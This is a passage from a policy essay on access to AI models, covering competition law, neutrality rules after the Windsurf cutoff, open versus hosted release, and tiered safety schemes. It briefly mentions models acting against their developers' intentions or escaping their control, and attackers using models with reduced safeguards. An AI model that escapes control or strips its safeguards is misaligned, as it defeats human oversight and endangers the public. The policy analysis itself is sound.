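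The episode is good evidence that important institutions want access they can't get. It is weaker evidence for requiring providers to grant access, because in the spring Anthropic wanted to admit more users than the US government would allow. A European access requirement would not have helped in June either, since Anthropic could not have served a bank in Frankfurt without defying the American order.

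### The essential-facilities doctrine

Competition law already offers a way to force access. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a firm that controls an input its competitors can't do without may have to share it. In the classic American case, from 1912, a group of railway companies controlled the railway bridges and terminals that their competitors needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis.

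In the EU, the doctrine falls under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, takes the conditions from three Court of Justice judgments: *Magill* (1995), *Bronner* (1998) and *IMS Health* (2004). In the United States, the doctrine falls under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation, and the usual statement of the test comes from a federal appeals court's decision in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983).

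| Condition | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the owner | Dominant in its market | Monopolist |
| Need for the input | Indispensable for competing | Competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it |
| Refusal | Likely to eliminate competition in the downstream market | Owner denies the facility to a competitor |
| Owner's defence | Objective justification | Sharing is not feasible |
| Extra condition for intellectual property | Refusal blocks a new product | None |

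"Indispensable" is a strict standard. In *Bronner*, a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use the home-delivery network of the country's dominant publisher. The Court found no duty to share because the smaller firm could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient.

Few models would meet this condition today. A start-up that loses access to Claude can buy from OpenAI or Google, or host an open-weight model that is a few months behind. It is also doubtful that any provider is dominant. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40 per cent of spending on hosted access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. EU courts presume dominance from about 50 per cent, although a lower share can be enough with other evidence.

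The doctrine would also be hard for banks to use, because it protects competition in a downstream market and Anthropic does not compete with them. Nagel complained that some banks had the model while others did not. That complaint fits better under another part of Article 102, which forbids a dominant firm from putting some customers at a disadvantage by treating equivalent transactions differently. A bank could argue that no other model in April 2026 found the same flaws. But such a lead may last only months, and an abuse case usually takes years.

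American courts are even more reluctant. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which concerned a telephone company's duty to share its network, the Supreme Court said that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and did not need to decide whether to. The main precedent for a duty to deal with a competitor is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that ran three of the four ski mountains at Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner its lift tickets even at the full retail price. The company gave up revenue to hurt a competitor and could not show a normal business reason for doing so. In *Trinko*, the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of liability.

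Zapata Sevilla wants European authorities to set strict conditions for forcing companies to share models as well. He argues that they have relaxed the conditions for forced sharing since the *Microsoft* judgment of 2007, and that doing so for AI would be a mistake because it would increase competition among today's applications but reduce the reward for building the next model. He adds that large technology companies have to use their successes to pay for failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus.

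He concedes that indispensability may be too strict a condition for digital markets. He would relax it and focus on the owner's reasons for refusing access. Authorities would find an abuse only if objective evidence, such as the lost revenue in *Aspen Skiing*, left no valid explanation except a wish to exclude competitors. He also advises against special access legislation, partly because telecoms regulation kept expanding after two decades of liberalisation.

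His point about incentives is strongest against free or very cheap access. It is weaker against a duty to sell at the ordinary price, because the provider would still earn its usual margin. Under his test, one valid safety reason would also be enough to defeat the claim, and a provider can nearly always name some danger in supplying a powerful model.

The Court of Justice has since moved in the other direction. In its *Android Auto* judgment (2025), it held that a dominant firm that built a platform for others to use may abuse its position by shutting out an app, even if the platform is not indispensable to that app. A model that developers can reach through a public interface resembles such a platform. But the Court accepted that a firm may refuse access that would endanger the platform's security. A dispute over a model would probably depend on whether the firm's safety reason was genuine.

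### Neutrality rules and the Windsurf case

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a statute that would require every provider of a foundation model to treat similarly situated customers alike, with no need to prove that the provider is dominant. They base it on the rule against "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in the US Communications Act of 1934, which applied to telephone companies.

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up that sold a coding tool whose default model ran on Claude. Anthropic sells a rival tool, Claude Code. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose its direct access to Claude models. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a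 conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users left for competing tools. The sale to OpenAI then collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another coding start-up, Cognition, bought what remained.

The draft statute would forbid unreasonable differences in price, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and available model versions. Providers could not favour companies they own or invest in when computing power is short, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an app's confidential business information to compete with it. They could still charge more for faster service. They would have to publish their prices and their policies on quality and on denying service. Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under this rule. Anthropic might reply that a company about to join its largest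 competitor is not "similarly situated" to other customers, a term the draft does not define.

The rule would not force a provider to sell a model, so Anthropic could have kept Mythos to itself. Once it supplied JPMorgan Chase, though, a comparable bank could ask why it had to wait. The draft lets providers refuse sanctioned organisations, obey government orders, and protect against illegal activity and security incidents. The exception for government orders would have covered the June shutdown, and the last one would probably cover careful vetting.

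One weakness of the draft is that its definition of a foundation model includes almost any software that uses statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. A small company selling a spam filter would have the same duties as OpenAI. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes duties that apply only when other products depend on a service and can't easily switch, the provider competes with its own customers, and the provider can give those customers worse service.

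Besanson and Celani expect providers to harm competitors mostly through small, lasting differences in service, because an open refusal attracts attention. They propose an audit comparing the provider's own applications with those of outside customers in the same region, on the same service tier and under the same load. They suggest investigating gaps above about 15 per cent that persist over a week without a documented reason. For example, if 95 per cent of requests from the provider's own coding tool finish within 2 seconds, and the same share of a competitor's finish within 2.4 seconds, the gap is 20 per cent. The audit would also compare refusal rates. Where a model chooses which outside tools or services to use, the provider would keep records showing whether work was steered towards its own.

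Neither proposal is law. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) points out that legislators required railways, and later telegraph and telephone companies, to serve customers without discrimination. The EU's Digital Markets Act has similar rules for large online platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

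### Telling safety vetting from unfair exclusion

A provider can send the same short refusal to a dangerous customer and to a competitor. Besanson and Celani admit that a provider can plausibly attribute differences in treatment to capacity, safety or preventing abuse. In the Windsurf case, the public learned of the competitive motive because Kaplan volunteered it. If Anthropic had kept to its explanation about capacity, Windsurf could hardly have disputed it. A safety explanation is even harder to challenge, because the evidence may be a secret method of bypassing the model's safeguards.

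European banks were in a similar position in April, unable to tell whether they were waiting for Anthropic's security checks or for the White House, or whether American banks came first. The reports suggest that the checks and the White House both played a part. But a bank that loses business to an American competitor while it waits suffers the same harm whatever the reason.

The essential-facilities doctrine handles this problem worst. A court would have to decide years later whether a safety reason was genuine, and under Zapata Sevilla's version the provider would win if the reason was merely valid. A customer would have to prove less under a neutrality statute, but a court applying the statute's security exception would face the same question. Besanson and Celani's audits do better on speed and reliability, which an outsider can measure, but they help less with eligibility. An auditor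 can count the applicants a provider rejected but can't tell from the count whether they were dangerous.

Supporters of access can reply that telephone regulation faced the same difficulty. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines, saying this protected the network. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the Federal Communications Commission rejected the general ban but let telephone companies propose standards against devices that would do real harm. Lawrence, who was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division when he wrote *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, reports that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. He credits the rule change with the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem. He also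 says that competition between telephone networks improved them more than rules requiring them to share facilities did, which counts somewhat against applying the lesson to the models themselves.

The equivalent of a technical standard for a model would be a published list of what an applicant must show. An applicant might have to show that it runs critical systems, controls which employees use the model, and has enough staff to fix the flaws they find, which would also address FINMA's concern. The provider would decide by a deadline and give written reasons, and a refused applicant could appeal to an independent body that can see confidential evidence. Existing proposals include parts of this. Ramzanali and Rajan would require published policies on denying service, and Besanson and Celani want fast dispute resolution and interim measures. Neither proposal would require the provider to give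 reasons to each applicant it refuses.

The comparison with telephones is limited because a customer who passes vetting may still misuse a model later or let someone else in, whereas a telephone that passes a laboratory test behaves the same way in a customer's house. The Next Web reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos through private channels soon after its limited launch. Publishing the criteria would also help impostors prepare their applications.

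The hardest part is deciding whether a customer should have access while its appeal is pending. Windsurf had five days' notice, so a six-month appeal would have been useless to it. An appeal body can grant temporary access and later withdraw it, but the customer will still know about any software flaws it found in the meantime. This matters little for a model the provider already sells to the general public, as in Windsurf's case, but it matters a lot for a model like Mythos. Published criteria, reasons and appeals therefore seem a good answer for ordinary hosted access but only a partial one for vetted access.

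They also do nothing when a government itself decides who gets access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the US government had not published its June order. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, according to Dawn. Appealing to OpenAI would not help a company that the government had turned down.

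### What hosted access leaves out

Customers with a legal right to hosted access still depend on the provider and its government. In June, American users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, although the order was about foreigners. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, complained that the EU was "queuing" for access to Mythos and that the United States could close the queue overnight. Buying from several providers reduces the risk, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all subject to American export controls.

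Some customers turned to open-weight models. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so the rising cost of closed models, which Dawn also mentions, probably explains more of the fall than the shutdown does.

Hosted access is not private either. A bank that scans its software with Mythos may reveal its unrepaired flaws to Anthropic. This was an issue in the talks with ENISA, which covered how much access the company would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. A contract can limit what the provider stores and who may read it. But a provider that promised not to look at its customers' traffic would lose the ability to notice misuse, the main safety advantage of hosted access over published weights.

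Models are also harder to inspect without the weights. A customer who sees only replies can't look inside the model, or even be sure that it is the same one as yesterday. In September neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos ENISA was testing, and Anthropic had also released a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. An access duty could require the provider to run outside researchers' experiments on its own servers and hand over the internal measurements, but the researchers would still have to trust the provider about which model produced them.

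## The case for keeping open release voluntary

Both kinds of duty would take a decision away from developers, either whether to publish a model or which customers to serve. A larger group of companies, investors and researchers wants developers to keep these decisions and governments to make open release easier and more rewarding. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) call this agenda "promote and protect" in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

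Hardly anyone in this group argues directly against a duty to release, because for most of 2026 they saw a ban as the threat. Much of their case against compulsion must therefore be inferred from what they wrote against restriction.

### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 letter

In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that further government rules could restrict or even ban open-source AI, perhaps by accident. They were writing on 19 June 2026, a week after the US export-control order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They cited that order, a new executive order on reviewing models, a draft bill in Congress and talk of the government taking shares in AI companies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, published the article in his own newsletter after many media outlets had declined it.

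Lambert and Xu say open source is safe, secure and good for economic growth, and cite its role in the world's software. The comparison with software is only partly right, because nobody can read trillions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, and fixing a model usually means training it further rather than correcting a faulty line.

Three weeks later, Lambert (2026) was gloomier in *6 months to live for open models*. He expected that once an open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos, the US government would ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly stronger than GLM-5.2. He thought a ban would fail unless China imposed one too, since criminals could still download the model and only law-abiding Americans would lose access. He also complained that no large company defended open models in Washington, and called for a coalition.

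Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz. On 27 July, the Washington Examiner's opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reported that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models like it. Some proposals would have applied only to Chinese models. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to an American start-up's improved version of one. On 22 July, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies objected that a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept access to the models. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey in Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products.

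The larger companies followed on 24 July with the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft led the effort, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The version on Nvidia's website has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face, Mistral, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz.

The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. Customers can also change supplier without losing their data or what they have built. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a published model and can hardly trace modified copies. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that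 outsiders could not inspect for faults.

The letter's signatories ask the government for computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also want policymakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with its unlawful uses through narrower rules. They do not ask for a duty to release models, and they would remain free to keep any model private.

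The list had 235 names by 2 August, by Willison's count, and more than 270 a day later, when the copy on Microsoft's website included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter appeared, it published its own position, which opposed a ban but stressed the risks of misuse.

So many signatures show that many in the industry would have opposed a ban, but they are weak evidence that the signatories will keep publishing models. OpenAI and Google sell their strongest models as hosted services. Others profit from openness without releasing anything themselves. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia gains from having many small developers, because they all need chips. It also notes that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of the kind of distillation that the letter defends.

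### From competition to a case against compulsion

A company can profit from giving a model away if it sells something that people use alongside it, such as cloud computing. When the model costs nothing, customers have more to spend on the servers that run it. Lambert names Microsoft and Meta as companies with this kind of commercial reason to publish weights. Smaller developers may publish to win users and attention from better-known competitors. If competition already produces open models, a legal duty would mostly bind the companies that lose by publishing and weaken their reason to invest.

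This argument combines several claims that its supporters make separately. The July signatories say that open weights increase competition, which is different from saying that competition will keep producing them. Lambert describes the commercial motive to urge companies to publish, and does not conclude that a duty is unnecessary.

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), the policy researcher Ben Brooks wrote that the large American developers were settling on a rule of keeping their frontier models closed and openly releasing only less capable ones, which they justified by uncertainty about the risks. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, its first open language model in years, two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5.

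Brooks objects that risk depends on how much confidence the estimates deserve, as well as on the probability and size of a harm. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 per cent on the basis of many past cases, and another guesses the same figure, he would allow the first estimate to justify much stricter rules. He wants powerful open models to be legal by default, with restrictions only where a risk is unacceptable and no cheaper measure would reduce it. To judge the state of the evidence, he relied on the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found no consensus on manipulation by AI and called AI's effect on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders unclear.

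Brooks also says that a model's own safeguards are one layer among several. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse. Companies that build products on it can filter requests. Outside the AI industry, banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix software, and suppliers can control the chemicals and DNA needed to make a weapon. A criminal who removes a model's refusals still has to get past the other layers. He concludes that governments should not treat closed hosting as the main protection against catastrophe.

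Brooks's principle has held up better than his evidence. In 2025 he wrote that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". Since then Anthropic has built Mythos Preview, and open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. A government could now present much firmer evidence than Brooks had, at least on cyberattacks. It would still have to show that patching and other less burdensome measures were not enough.

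A harder problem for Brooks's standard is that open release can't be undone. If a government waits until it is confident that a particular model is dangerous, the model may already be published, and restricting it would no longer work. Brooks partly addresses this by accepting that the law could require an outside evaluation before release. The developer would share the findings with government institutes such as CAISI and AISI and record why it decided to publish, but it would still make the decision itself.

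Neither argument counts directly against a release duty. Brooks demands strong evidence before the law restricts access to technology, and a duty would widen access. One could naturally infer from his principle that any burden on a developer also needs strong evidence, in this case that voluntary release is failing and that compulsion would do better. The argument from layers even helps supporters of a duty, because publishing a model does less harm if banks and software vendors provide enough protection.

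The last argument for keeping release voluntary is that a later government could prohibit release with the same tools needed to compel it: a legal definition of a frontier model, reports from developers, inspectors and penalties. This is also an inference, since none of these writers makes the argument in this form. The closest is *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, which argues that the greater risk is a government that restricts how the industry develops and favours one type of model over another.

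Events in 2026 both support and weaken this argument. The US government took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline using existing export-control powers, so refusing to create a release duty would not have protected them. Still, the power to require release can be closely linked to the power to block it. Upadhyay and colleagues' proposal for analog models would enforce a release duty partly through the same export-control statute. The argument therefore seems good against giving one agency a general power over releases. It has less force against a narrow condition in a grant or contract, which creates no new power over developers who take no public money.

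### American policy since 2024

American policy has mostly let developers decide whether to release their models openly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a study of models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The NTIA recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them yet. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, but also too little to conclude that restrictions would never be justified.

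The NTIA described monitoring in three steps. The government would first collect evidence about what models can do and how people use them. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each type of risk. If a model crossed a threshold, the government would consider restricting its weights or acting elsewhere, such as by controlling physical materials. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this well.

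Closed models were meant to serve as an early warning. If a closed model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, an open one will probably be able to later, and the NTIA called the time between them the "policymaking runway". This partly answers the problem of irreversibility in Brooks's argument, since a government can gather evidence from the closed model before anyone publishes an open equivalent. But the runway is short, since AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, less than the nine months the NTIA's own study took.

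The NTIA also recommended supporting openness through research funding and possibly tax and spending measures. Both the Biden and Trump administrations broadly followed this approach. Ramaswamy and Perault write that, at the end of Biden's term, the Commerce Department left open-weight models out of a new export rule because their benefits "currently" outweighed the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models in July 2025.

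This support was less secure than it looked. In April 2026 Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that nobody in Congress was calling for a ban on open source, but by late July officials were discussing one. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that such uncertainty does lasting harm, because developers that fear a later crackdown will keep their models closed, and they blame earlier hostility in Washington for part of China's lead in open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

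Congress has since taken a small step towards promoting open models. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 27 August 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) gives the bill's official purpose as directing the Secretary of Commerce to support the adoption and use of American open AI models. Evans's office says in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) that the Commerce Department would identify what keeps people from using these models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help the models compete.

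The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries on risks to personal and business data, security of supply, accuracy, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and whether they help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would publish the results and compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capability and performance. Only models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available would qualify for support.

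A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, five days after its introduction. The full Energy and Commerce Committee is next, but there is no sign of a vote so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills in a separate bipartisan AI package had reached the House floor either.

According to its sponsor, H.R. 10152 would not require developers to publish anything. It would mainly raise demand for American open models, by making them easier to adopt and publicising the faults of their foreign competitors. Higher demand may persuade some companies to release more. But if an American developer decides that its best model is worth more as a hosted service, the bill gives the Commerce Department no way to change that decision.

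### Meta's change of course

Meta has already reconsidered how openly to release its models. It published the first Llama model in February 2023 and stronger versions over the following two years. Brooks recalls that the company once described open source as a way to "control our own destiny". By the summer of 2025, it had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed, citing new safety concerns.

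The effect on the supply of strong American open models was large. Lambert (2026) wrote in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that the leading open models had once almost always been Llamas and now all came from China. In his timeline of key open-weight releases for an October lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), the last Llama dates from July 2024. Of the eleven models he lists after it, through August 2026, ten are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta has not abandoned openness entirely, since he lists its newer Muse line next to Llama under open weights in the same lecture, and the company was among the first to sign the July letter.

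Meta's case also suggests that friendly policy may not be enough. The company signalled its change of course in the same summer that the White House endorsed open models. Fear of future regulation may still have played a part, but so may the cost of training and the hope of selling the models. Brooks himself concedes that open alternatives "aren't inevitable". He expects that if progress depends on ever more computing power, only firms with large profits from another business will be willing to give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time.

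When a developer stops publishing, the weights users have already downloaded keep working, but this protects users less as the model ages. Lambert points out that businesses built on open models count on those models continuing to improve. A model that was three months behind the closed frontier when its developer stopped would be fifteen months behind a year later.

The best reply that supporters of voluntary release have is that new companies have started publishing open models without any government compelling them. Soon after Meta retreated from open release, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were publishing stronger models than Llama, and Amazon has entered as well. The best open models are still only months behind the best closed ones.

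But most of the replacements come from China, and the commercial and political motives for releasing them could change, as they did at Meta. A restriction on Chinese models would also remove most of the supply for American users, which explains why supporters of voluntary release opposed one so strongly in July. An American release duty would not apply to Moonshot or Zhipu, so it could secure a supply only from American laboratories.

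Lambert, who firmly opposes restrictions, doubts that individual companies will keep releasing open models. According to 4o4-ai's *the inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he sees the number of organisations releasing near-frontier open models shrinking because training costs are rising and companies are under pressure to earn money from their models. He proposes a consortium in which several companies share the cost. Members could commit by contract to publish, which would give users more security than a single company's goodwill, though a member could still leave when the contract ended.

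Public money could fill part of the gap. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) describes a bill, approved by the committee, that would create a national resource to give researchers computing power and datasets. Ramaswamy and Perault want more public computing of this kind, and cite Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which has spent over €24.6 million on more than 60 open-source projects. That average of roughly €400,000 per project can maintain an important piece of software, but Konwinski puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Public funding on the present scale is therefore more likely to produce specialised models and research tools than a replacement for a frontier laboratory's best work.

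Governments are also large customers, and Ramaswamy and Perault expect more developers to choose open release if public agencies show a preference for it. But they ask only that agencies consider open and proprietary products on equal terms, account for the cost of switching suppliers later, and require systems from different suppliers to work together. These rules would make an agency less dependent on one company, but a developer could still close its next model unless the contract required publication.

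Ramaswamy and Perault come close to requiring open release in their advice on research. They suggest that the government require grant recipients to release non-sensitive data and results under open licences, so a researcher who accepted the money would have a legal duty to publish. The Manhattan Institute's offer of antitrust protection applies the same kind of bargain to AI models, which are much more valuable. The two proposals differ more over how much the state should ask for than over whether it may ask for publication in return for a benefit.

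## The case for safeguards before openness

Supporters of voluntary release leave it to the developer to judge whether a model is safe to publish. Other researchers, companies and legislators want evidence of safety before a model is published. Their main argument is that nobody can undo publication, so they would rather wait, which keeps the option of publishing later.

Whether it is better to test a model before publishing it depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that publishing a model brings 8 units of benefit over its useful life, that it has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would do 200 units of harm. Publishing at once then has an average net benefit of 8 − 0.05 × 200 = −2 units. Suppose also that a three-month test would show with certainty whether the model is dangerous, and that the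 delay reduces the benefit by 1 unit. Testing first, and publishing only if the model is safe, has an average net benefit of 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 units. But if the chance of danger is only 0.1 per cent, the average is 7.8 units for publishing at once and about 7 for testing first. The two choices are equally good when the chance of danger is about 0.5 per cent, which explains why most proposals of this kind exempt weak models.

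The argument assumes that people learn something or improve their defences while they wait. If the test is uninformative and nobody prepares, the delay loses 1 unit and brings no benefit. Waiting isn't fully reversible either, because a hospital that adopts another model during the delay may never switch.

### Two tiered schemes

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that a model should become more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They call their scheme tiered but don't number the tiers or give numerical thresholds. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download its weights through a vetting scheme like those that guard medical and genetic data. Other people could experiment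 with the model in a sandbox without obtaining the weights. A model too dangerous even for this limited access would stay closed.

Letting vetted users download model weights is the weakest part of the scheme. Meta at first shared the weights of its original Llama model only with approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public forum about a week later.

Before making a model more open, its developer would have to test it for specific threats, such as helping someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Özcan and colleagues recommend the "safety case", a structured argument that links a precise claim about safety to the evidence for it. National AI safety institutes and outside specialists would develop the thresholds and tests, developers would apply them before release, and governments would regulate use, with no single body having the final say.

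Experts can reach different conclusions about the same danger. In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences found that specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND, an American research organisation, tested general-purpose language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that making a biological weapon still took substantial expertise. But an official who relied on the National Academies might only monitor a model that one who relied on RAND would hold back.

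Özcan and colleagues argue that leaving these decisions to each company is worse. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its closed model Opus 4 because it might help with weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had a common test to compare the two models' risks.

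Toh and Jain (2026) propose a more exact scheme with three tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, written for the SAFE AI Foundation. Tier 1 is for learning and contains deliberately limited models with open weights. Tier 2 is for research and business. Its users may have to register and identify themselves as the models become more capable, and the weights may be open or restricted. Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations can use them, and the weights are never public.

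An independent body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

A tutoring system rated 1, 3, 1 and 1 would therefore be in Tier 3, because it can act for long periods without supervision. The autonomy rating is hard to apply to weights alone, since anyone who downloads a model can connect it to tools and let it run. If the body rated what users could build with a model, it would probably put many existing open-weight models in Tier 3.

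Under MAIAM, a developer provides evidence that the model passes tests for dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards survive fine-tuning meant to remove them. A model with good evidence gets the widest access its tier permits, and one with poor evidence can move up a tier. But no amount of evidence can move a frontier model down, because its capability rating keeps it in Tier 3. It could move to Tier 2 only if "frontier" means close to the best models of the day, since newer models would eventually surpass it. Toh and Jain seem to prefer a fixed test of dangerous capability, which an ageing model would still fail. Under a fixed test, MAIAM is incompatible with a duty to release frontier models, even after a delay.

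Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, proposes a third scheme, according to SmarterX. It would start with monitored hosted access and move towards publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it.

### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position on its website in July 2026. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He most fears an authoritarian government having stronger AI than the United States, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army.

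His second fear is that people will use models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei would instead require developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Weaker models built by start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would show whether open models pose an additional risk and whether developers can reduce it. He says testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

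He agrees with much of the July industry letter, including its claims about competition and customer control. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to develop and distribute.

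The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours and send the correction to millions of computers. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports the letter with the July break-in at Hugging Face, where safeguards on closed models hindered the defenders. The attackers were also closed models, but with reduced safeguards. This is good evidence about software, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry about biological viruses. A government could accept both arguments and set a much stricter test for biological capabilities than for cyber ones.

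Anthropic would benefit commercially from a testing requirement that slowed its open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. The firm thinks Amodei's exemption for less capable models is the right structure, but says AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

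Amodei's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and he opposed a ban that would have removed some of his company's cheapest competitors. OpenAI, another closed developer, asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules that included evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

Amodei's post left open what should happen when a model fails. Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department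 would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

The framework behind the bill covers only companies that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These thresholds protect small companies, but they fall short of Amodei's call to test every sufficiently capable model. A company that built a strong model cheaply, for example by distillation, could publish the weights without a test.

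### The rules in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

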